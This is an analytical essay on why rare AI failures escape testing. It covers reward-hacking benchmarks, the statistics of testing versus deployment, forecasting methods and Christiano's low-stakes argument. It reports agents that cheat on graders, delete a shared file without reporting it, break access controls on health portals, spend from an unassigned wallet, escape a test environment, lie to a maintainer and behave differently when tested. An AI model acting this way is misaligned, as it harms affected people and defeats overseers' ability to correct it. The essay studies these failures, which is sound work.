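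Developers increasingly train AI agents on tasks that software can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. These tests are an imperfect score because code can pass them without doing what the user wanted. NIST, the American standards agency, explains that reinforcement learning can lead models towards unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking.

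Training can spread a rare cheat quickly. Suppose a model cheats in 0.1% of its attempts, and cheating always passes while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. In each round, the developer keeps the attempts that passed and trains the model to imitate them. The ratio of cheating to honest attempts then grows tenfold per round, and cheating makes up half of all attempts after three rounds. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, reaching half would take about 66 rounds. Real training is more complicated, and models get better at honest work as they train, but the example suggests that cheating should spread fastest on tasks that models can rarely do properly.

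Tests of finished models fit that expectation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that grades the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. In 72% of cases of cheating, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the shortcut.

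The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models' agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

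| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The best and worst models' cheating rates differ almost 80-fold, which shows that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating. Anyone who tests for cheating would notice a rate of 62.8%. The low rates are harder to interpret because they are averages across scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second pattern would be a serious weakness in one kind of task.

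The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to check each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. It treats its figures as lower bounds because this check may miss some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models tested broke the rules at times, and that when asked afterwards, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

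Most known misbehaviour by agents does little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints, of which a language model rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, only 6% concern reward hacking, and people are more likely to post about serious incidents than trivial ones. The ratings still support the reply that most errors do little harm, but the 121 severe cases may account for most of the total harm. If each severe case did 100 times as much harm as each of the others, the severe cases would account for 78% of the total.

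In one of the worst known cases, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to InternetUA. Their only goal was a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation, and they broke in to look for the answers.

### Less optimisation, more scores and better checks

A developer can limit how hard the system optimises. Picking the highest-scoring of n answers can make a flaw at most n times as common as in random answers, however badly the score overrates it, so the limit holds even when the developer knows nothing about the score's errors. But the developer needs a separate measure of quality to find the point where quality is highest. In the worked example, the score keeps rising long after quality peaks.

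Reinforcement learning has no equally simple limit. Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the model near its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. The same KL divergence can also allow very different risks. Choosing the best of 100 answers produces a divergence of 3.6 nats, and 9.5% of the chosen answers are flawed. A model with the same divergence could give flawed answers about 62% of the time if its behaviour had shifted only towards the flaw.

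Another option is to rate each answer by the lowest of several scores. Suppose that two scores each overrate one answer in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both overrate only one answer in a million, and the top-rated answer of 1,000 is flawed 0.1% of the time instead of 63%. But if half of the answers that one score overrates are also overrated by the other, the figure is still 39%. Scores trained on similar data will probably share many errors. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld tested three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks. A language model acting as judge detected clear cases well, and extra tests hidden from the agent added very little.

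Developers can also close the loopholes. Simple changes to the test environments in Thaman's benchmark cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without making the models less successful at the tasks. However, such changes block only the shortcuts that someone has thought of.

Fresh human checks can catch errors that nobody has anticipated, and they work best on the answers the system selects. In the worked example, a reviewer has a 2% chance of seeing the flaw in 20 random answers, but an 86% chance in 20 winners, each the highest-scoring of 100. Optimisation makes a rare error more frequent and therefore easier to find, provided that people review the results before anyone acts on them.

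Developers can then retrain the reward model on what the reviewers find. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × ln k. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape from round to round, which they did not test. It also assumes that the reviewers can recognise a flaw. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human judgements, learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the same people had done more reviews from the same camera angle, they would have rewarded the same behaviour.

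When agents share their work, rejecting a cheat may not be enough to stop it from spreading either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too, and 34% still cheated when they could see that an AI reviewer had rejected it. Developers who run teams of agents should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

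## Language models and agents: behaviour too rare to appear in tests

A developer can train away a cheat or a flaw only after somebody has noticed it, and tests may not reveal it. A company may test a new model on thousands or even millions of inputs, and its users may then send it billions. A failure that never occurred in testing can therefore happen regularly after release, even if the tests were representative and nobody is trying to cause it.

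### The gap between testing and use

Suppose that a failure has probability ε per use and that uses are independent. The chance that m tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, which is close to e^(−mε) when ε is small. The chance that N uses show it at least once is about 1 − e^(−Nε). The chance that testing misses the failure and use then reveals it is therefore about

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

With 10,000 tests and 10 million uses, this gives the following results.

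| Failure rate per use | Tests miss it | Users meet it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 100% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 99.995% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 63% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 10% | 10% |

A one-in-a-million failure will almost certainly not appear in 10,000 tests, but will occur about ten times in 10 million uses. The chance that a failure is missed in testing and then appears in use is above one half for any failure rate between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 14 million. The ratio between those limits equals the ratio of uses to tests, here 1,000, so testing ten times as much does not reduce it if use also grows tenfold. A tester needs about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure. The same arithmetic sets the distance a driverless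 fleet must cover without a death.

Developers also tend to try each prompt only a few times, although a language model can answer the same prompt differently. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small open models, first five times each and then 150 times. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate of unsafe answers, but they missed at least half of the prompts that could produce one.

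Some of the extra prompts may have been counted as failing because of grading errors. An automated judge labelled the answers, and one of the researchers agreed with it on only 80% of a sample. With 150 answers per prompt, a single wrong verdict is enough to make a prompt count as failing. Still, the hidden failures were partly predictable. A predictor given only the first five answers to other prompts ranked the prompts that had passed by risk, and the riskiest tenth contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures. Testers with a limited budget can therefore find more hidden failures by looking near known ones.

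### Forecasting from near misses

A prompt that has never produced a bad answer may still have a small chance of producing one, and those small chances contain information about larger deployments. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a team mostly from Anthropic, used them to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries the model will meet in use.
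2. Estimate, for each query, the probability p that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. Testers can sample many answers and count the bad ones. If they care about one specific answer, they can calculate p directly from the model's output probabilities.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
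5. Fit a straight line and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the share of cases above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor, bringing it closer to zero. The factor is two-thirds in the invented example below.

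| Queries | Highest p among them | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each of the first 1,000 queries is very unlikely to produce a bad answer, but based on the trend, a million queries will probably include one that readily does.

In the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with each query meant to elicit instructions for making the substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for up to 500,000. Their method fits only the highest scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

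| Forecast | Typical error, fitting the highest scores | Typical error, fitting all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the queries | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 queries) | 20-fold | 320-fold |

A curve that describes typical queries well can thus be off by a factor of thousands on the worst ones. But even the better method makes large, uneven errors. Its forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in p was below 0.02. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

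The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller and more realistic test. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the instructions. Forecasts of the highest p were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and they were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether a model needs more work before release.

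The deployments in these tests were at most about a thousand times larger than the samples. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on the same plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and a longer extrapolation is more likely to miss something absent from the sample. The researchers also assumed that queries in deployment come from the same source as the sample and that attackers don't adapt to the model the way KataGo's attackers did.

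### Failures without near misses

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses where these forecasts go wrong. Chance variation in the highest scores affects every forecast and tends to make it too high when the scores are plotted in the usual way. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the sample lacks a rare kind of input that appears in real use, because the forecast is then too low.

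In the invented example, suppose that one query in 100,000 is of a separate kind, such as a request in an unusual file format, that makes the model fail half the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these. The fitted line still predicts that the highest failure probability among a million queries is 1 in 60, but about ten of those queries have a failure probability of one half. The testers fitted the line correctly, but it describes a different population of queries from the one that causes the failures.

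Real prompts can cause such errors too. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

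A better way of fitting the line would not solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a forecast based only on common inputs cannot predict how a model will score on rare ones if the two sets of scores are barely related. They also prove that two sources of inputs can be almost identical overall, as measured by KL divergence, and still have very different highest scores once the deployment is large enough. The bound on misfit in rare regions has the same weakness.

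Their own remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small sample and a large "deployment", forecast the worst scores in the deployment from the sample, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and made the model far less likely to reveal the password. A gentler version cut the squared error 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. But the training needs examples of the rare inputs, and the researchers tested the results only on the kinds of input they had trained on, so there is no evidence yet that the method makes failures more predictable on kinds of input nobody has collected.

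### What the 2026 methods can resolve

OpenAI's researchers have tried to measure failure rates more directly by simulating a model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. An automated grader checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers checked their forecasts by applying the same grader to real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

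The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, they had the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

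This method can detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurs in at least about 0.003% of answers, or 1 in 33,000. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur about 30,000 times in a billion answers. The method is useful for moderately rare behaviour, but severe failures may be too rare for it to detect.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rarer behaviour in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst answers, create variations whose answers are at least as bad, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, six stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in a million. With 200 prompts per stage, that takes roughly 1,200 queries instead of millions. They applied the method to ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found severe cases of overlong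 answers with as few as 200 queries.

Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. The method needs a score that rises gradually before a failure, as the length of an answer does. If a failure has no warning signs, the early stages have nothing to select for, and the search can miss it for the same reason that extrapolation does.

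Developers can also look for failures after release. OpenAI acknowledged in January 2026 that some "unknown unknowns" appear only in real use, and described how reasoning models can read conversations for subtle signs that users were badly served. This method works best when the failure harms the user. If an agent breaks into someone else's website while doing what its user asked, the user may have no reason to react.

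Rarity also makes monitoring harder. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, a monitor that catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. Reviewers who keep finding nothing will probably become less attentive, like people who search images for rare targets.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

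These problems become more serious when a model can act. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until a person relies on it, whereas an agent can send a payment or download a file by itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. The earliest dates from January and the latest from 6 October, but most occurred in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Three cases from June show the range:

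- An agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after finding a way around the site's access controls. OpenAI classed this case as critical and did not name the site.
- Another agent, during testing, found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used it to make a payment.
- A third was looking up public data and ended up accessing and changing internal systems, in another case that OpenAI classed as critical.

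In the first two cases, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether the action was ethical or permitted, then went ahead anyway. A monitor that read this reasoning could in principle have stopped the agent both times. But OpenAI did not discover the wallet payment of 26 June until September, and the automated grader in the hospital-data case marked some of the agent's answers as correct.

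Many of these events happened before release. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the six cases OpenAI published on 16 September arose during training or evaluation. A test can do real harm if the agent has access to the live internet, so training and test runs should count towards N as well as m. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. This makes the tests safer but may make them less realistic, and unrealistic tools were already the main source of large errors in the ChatGPT forecasts.

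The incident with the greatest political effect was a breach of an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files in June 2026. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, citing the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that the government learned of the breach only in September, and that Albanese complained OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show delays and worries within the government too.

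The harm appears to have been small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that he called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

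Both judgements are reasonable. The harm was probably low largely because of what the portal contained, since the agent did get into files that were not public. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. The same behaviour on a system with patients' records could have done far more damage. The delay also shows how long an error can go uncorrected when the people who run the affected system don't know about it.

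### Nobody has published a rate for agents

OpenAI published the 19 cases without saying how many runs they came from, so they don't show how rare serious misbehaviour is. If its agents completed ten million comparable tasks in that period, the rate would be about two per million, but if they completed a billion, it would be about two per 100 million. The true number of cases is probably higher than 19, since OpenAI took months to find several of them.

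Published cases show that agents sometimes misbehave severely, but existing measurements don't show how often. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and use through OpenAI's programming interface, so their rates largely exclude the agents that can do the most harm. Gray Swan's cheating rates come from chosen test scenarios, and nobody knows how often such situations arise in ordinary work. To calculate a useful rate, researchers would need to know how many times agents were run, what access each agent had and what share of the runs someone checked.

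### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Insurers need to know both how often AI fails and how much each failure costs, so their evidence is directly relevant to the reply that most errors do little harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's analysis of public data. From 2023 to 2025, the company's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The company led the report and has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout and colleagues also warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident.

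Trout and colleagues also see signs that the worst losses are growing. In 2022, the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false claims from its AI search feature, which allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They expect that some current lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

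A fivefold rise in the average loss per incident would cancel the 80% fall in frequency. The report gives examples of large losses but no average, so we can't tell whether expected harm per use has risen or fallen. Total incidents still rose about fourfold. The largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even if AI becomes no more dangerous, just as the tallest of 400 people is usually taller than the tallest of 100. But the jump from a refund to contracts worth tens of millions seems too large for that to be the only explanation. People are also giving AI more consequential work, so the same kind of mistake can now cost much more.

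The low-stakes reply therefore looks right about the typical incident, but a few severe cases could still account for most of the harm, as with the user complaints about agents. Similarly, an insurer with heavy-tailed losses cannot rely on having many customers to even them out, because one claim could exceed all the premiums it collects.

### Many small errors or one shared flaw

The average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen independently. Suppose a model handles 10 million tasks a year. In one case, each task has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing. In the other, there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a faulty update causes one in every 1,000 tasks to fail throughout that year.

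| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate per task | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Failures in a typical year | 4 to 17 | 0 |
| Failures in the worst year of 1,000 | About 21 | About 10,000 |

A company could probably handle ten mistakes spread over a year, but ten thousand at once could overwhelm its staff, as San Francisco's power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance. If the system had run for years without a failure, the company would have had no warning.

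Language models are especially exposed to shared flaws because so many products depend on the same few models. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of deployments rely on three providers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). They cite a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that it could reinforce users' delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. They also describe a security hole that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customers' data.

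Shared flaws are easier to deal with in some ways. The faulty update in the example causes a failure in one task in 1,000, so 10,000 representative tests before release would almost certainly reveal it, and engineers could then fix every copy at once. A flaw is much harder to catch if it stays dormant until something triggers it everywhere, such as a particular date, a change to a popular website or a malicious instruction that spreads online. Even a very large number of tests before release may not include the trigger.

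Users can reduce their exposure by relying on more than one model. Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and that each provider offers several model families with different weaknesses. A backup works well when a model goes offline, but it helps less when the model keeps running and produces wrong results that look plausible, because someone has to notice the errors before switching.

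For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. They think private insurers could eventually offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, but almost none for larger ones.

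## Christiano's low-stakes setting: when average performance is enough

In 2021, Paul Christiano called a setting for training AI systems low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Errors in rare situations are unimportant in such a setting. Christiano's setting therefore gives the most careful version of the argument that these errors do little harm, although he meant it as a simpler problem to solve first, not as a description of the world.

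Christiano wanted to separate two difficulties in making AI do what people want. The first is finding a training objective that rewards the right behaviour. The second is ensuring that the trained system also behaves well in situations its training did not cover. He argued that in a low-stakes setting, a developer who solves the first can largely ignore the second.

### Why a good objective would be enough

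Suppose that a system meets a new kind of situation and gets it wrong. If the objective is good, it gives those decisions a low score. The developer adds them to the training data and retrains the system, which then stops making the error. Nobody has to foresee the situation, because the system can learn from it after it arises. The harm in the meantime has a simple limit:

total harm ≤ h × n

Here h is the most harm one decision can do, and n is the number of wrong decisions of this kind before the retrained system takes over.

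In Christiano's formal version, a system receives T inputs in sequence and produces an output for each. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system produces output y at step t and behaves ideally from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference in this value between two outputs at any step, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a decision. Because Uₜ assumes ideal behaviour afterwards, ρ includes only damage that later good decisions could not repair. It is therefore small when every mistake is easy to undo, but can be very large when some mistakes are irreversible.

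If yₜ is the actual output at step t and yₜ* is the ideal one, the loss from that step is Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ). The value that remains after one step is the starting point for the next, so the losses simply add up:

total loss = Σ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

Ordinary training can reduce a sum like this. For convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a poor solution, the theory of online learning guarantees that the total loss grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions. Christiano's goal, which allows for the delay, is a total loss of at most a constant times

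ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision then shrinks towards zero as T grows. Guarantees of this kind hold for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary chooses. If stakes were low, we would therefore also have much less reason to worry about adversaries making rare situations common.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. The total loss from T decisions can't exceed ρ × T, and the limit above is larger than that until T exceeds k². With a delay of 1,000 decisions, the limit isn't useful for the first million. A developer could lower the limit by running k learners in turn, so that each one gets its feedback before its next decision. The limit would then be ρ × √(k × T), which becomes useful after about k decisions.

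A bigger gap is that the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, because they are not convex. Christiano acknowledged this, but argued that it was reasonable to expect similar behaviour from them and that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this. Results since then have been mixed. KataGo's developers trained away the original ring attack, but new attackers beat the defended versions, and Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after software fixes.

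The argument also assumes an objective that scores every decision correctly. Christiano accepted that no one can compute such an objective, because the right decision may depend on facts that emerge only years later. One commenter pointed out that this shifts some of the difficulty to whoever scores the decisions. The scorer has to recognise the right decision, even though the system no longer has to make it at the first attempt in unfamiliar situations.

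### A wrong refund and a deleted archive

Suppose a shop uses an AI system to decide refund claims of up to $50. A new kind of fraudulent claim begins to arrive ten times a day, and the system approves every one. Staff notice after a week and need another week to retrain the system. By then it has approved 140 fraudulent claims, which cost the shop at most $7,000. This limit holds however strange the claims are, even if the fraudster designed them to deceive this particular system.

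The shop also has an AI agent that deletes unneeded files. Once a decade, the agent comes across an archive that looks redundant but holds the only copy of the shop's customer records, and losing it would cost $20 million. Retraining the agent after it deletes the archive can prevent a second deletion, but the shop will already have lost the $20 million.

| | Refund claims | Archive without a backup | Archive with a backup |
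|---|---|---|---|
| Situations of this kind | 10 a day | 1 a decade | 1 a decade |
| Worst harm per decision | $50 | $20 million | $2,000 |
| Wrong decisions before correction | 140 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit on total harm | $7,000 | $20 million | $2,000 |

If the agent mishandles the archive 10% of the time, the chance of losing the records in a given year is about 1%, and the expected loss is $200,000 a year. The shop would have to face more than 28 new kinds of refund fraud a year to lose as much. With a backup, the expected loss from the archive falls to $20 a year, even though the situation is just as rare and the agent is just as likely to make the mistake.

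Whether rare situations matter therefore depends on how often they occur, how much harm the worst single decision can do, whether anyone can undo that harm, and how quickly the developer can correct the system. Correction can only prevent errors after the first, and even a short delay can be too long if the system makes many decisions in that time. If 1,000 shops used the same refund system, the same two weeks could cost them $7 million in total.

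Stakes depend on a system's surroundings as well as on the system, so developers and users can lower them. The backup lowered them here, and caps and delays on payments can do the same for a bank.

Even then, small decisions can add up. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps. AI could still do great damage there if people did not understand the steps, because no one would know anything needed correcting. In terms of the limit above, h would be small but n could grow indefinitely.

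### How stakes change which system is better

A system with better average performance can be the right choice for one user and the wrong one for another. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows this with an economic model of AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so its errors are largest in the middle of long gaps.

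Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that tests each span once would make the bridge look safer than it is for someone crossing it. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but people still walk 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In the model, more training data similarly reduces errors everywhere without making them more even.

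If harm rises in proportion to error, users need only the average error to choose between systems, even when their stakes are high. Gans therefore adds an extra penalty for large errors:

payoff = 1 − v/q − φ × (v/q)²

Here v is the expected squared error on a task, q is the user's tolerance for error (so a low q means high stakes), and φ sets the size of the extra penalty. Users cannot tell in advance which tasks the system will do badly. The figures below are invented, with φ set to 1.

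| | Steady system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Error, v | 1 on every task | 0.5 on 99% of tasks, 20 on 1% |
| Average of v | 1 | 0.695 |
| Average of v² | 1 | 4.25 |
| Payoff with low stakes (q = 100) | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Payoff with high stakes (q = 5) | 0.760 | 0.691 |

The user with little at stake does slightly better with the uneven system, which has a 30% lower average error, while the user with a lot at stake does better with the steady one. The preference switches at a tolerance of about 11. Gans proves that there is exactly one switching point whenever one system has the better average and the other has the lower average of v².

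The result changes if users can recognise the tasks the AI handles badly. If the high-stakes user could identify the worst 1% and not use AI for them, the uneven system's payoff would rise to 0.88, well above the steady system's. Reliably warning users about such tasks can therefore help more than making the system's performance more even.

The model is not based on data, and the sorting follows from its assumption that large errors do disproportionate harm. That assumption is reasonable for many high-stakes uses, but buyers would also have to know how each system performs in rare situations. They could probably discover a weakness that affects one task in 100, but not one that affects one in a million. A buyer may also choose the uneven system because someone else, such as a pedestrian or a patient, would be harmed by its worst errors.

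### Why Christiano expected the assumption to fail

Christiano did not expect the low-stakes assumption to hold for powerful AI. It requires that all the world's AI systems together cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources from people. If they could, a system's errors might disable the process meant to correct them.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described a world of ten billion people and 100 billion AI systems as capable as humans. The AI systems would do almost all the work, including running most of the important militaries. If people then realised that things were going badly, they might have nobody else to give the work to, and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back. People could reach this point even if handing over each task had looked harmless.

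A commenter on Christiano's proposal later argued that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem largely solved, even though edge cases make a formal proof unlikely. The commenter added that many accounts of AI risk now depend on a deceptive system making abrupt, irreversible changes to the world, which is the part of the problem Christiano set aside.

The commenter's case is reasonable for tasks that people can check quickly, but weaker for other tasks. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that software can't easily check. Most of these faults are reversible, so they belong to the low-stakes problem. They suggest that developers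 don't yet have a good enough objective for this kind of work.

Christiano has since become much more worried about the high-stakes part. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he warned an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

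Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a week after the first lecture, asked Christiano about the nearer future. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%. He thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if developers did not slow down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

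These figures are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. But the low-stakes assumption would be unsafe even if the true risk were a tenth of Christiano's 10% estimate, because a takeover would be a single, enormous and irreversible loss.

Christiano also doubts that people would notice errors in time. He told Patel that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong and respond properly. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour. Developers may then get reassuring test results while errors occur outside the tests.

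An agent may interfere with the people who would correct it. Christiano's example in Toronto was a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. According to Field, the agent then lied to the project's maintainer and posed as another user to make the code seem acceptable. In the low-stakes argument, an error stays in the data until someone finds it. If a system hides its errors, n can keep growing even though the developer can retrain the system quickly.

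Better grading can help with this for a while. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expects it to work for the next few generations of models but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Training for the worst case

If a single failure could be catastrophic, developers need a system that avoids it from the start. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research made one of the first direct attempts to train a language system to this standard. Christiano had proposed the project.

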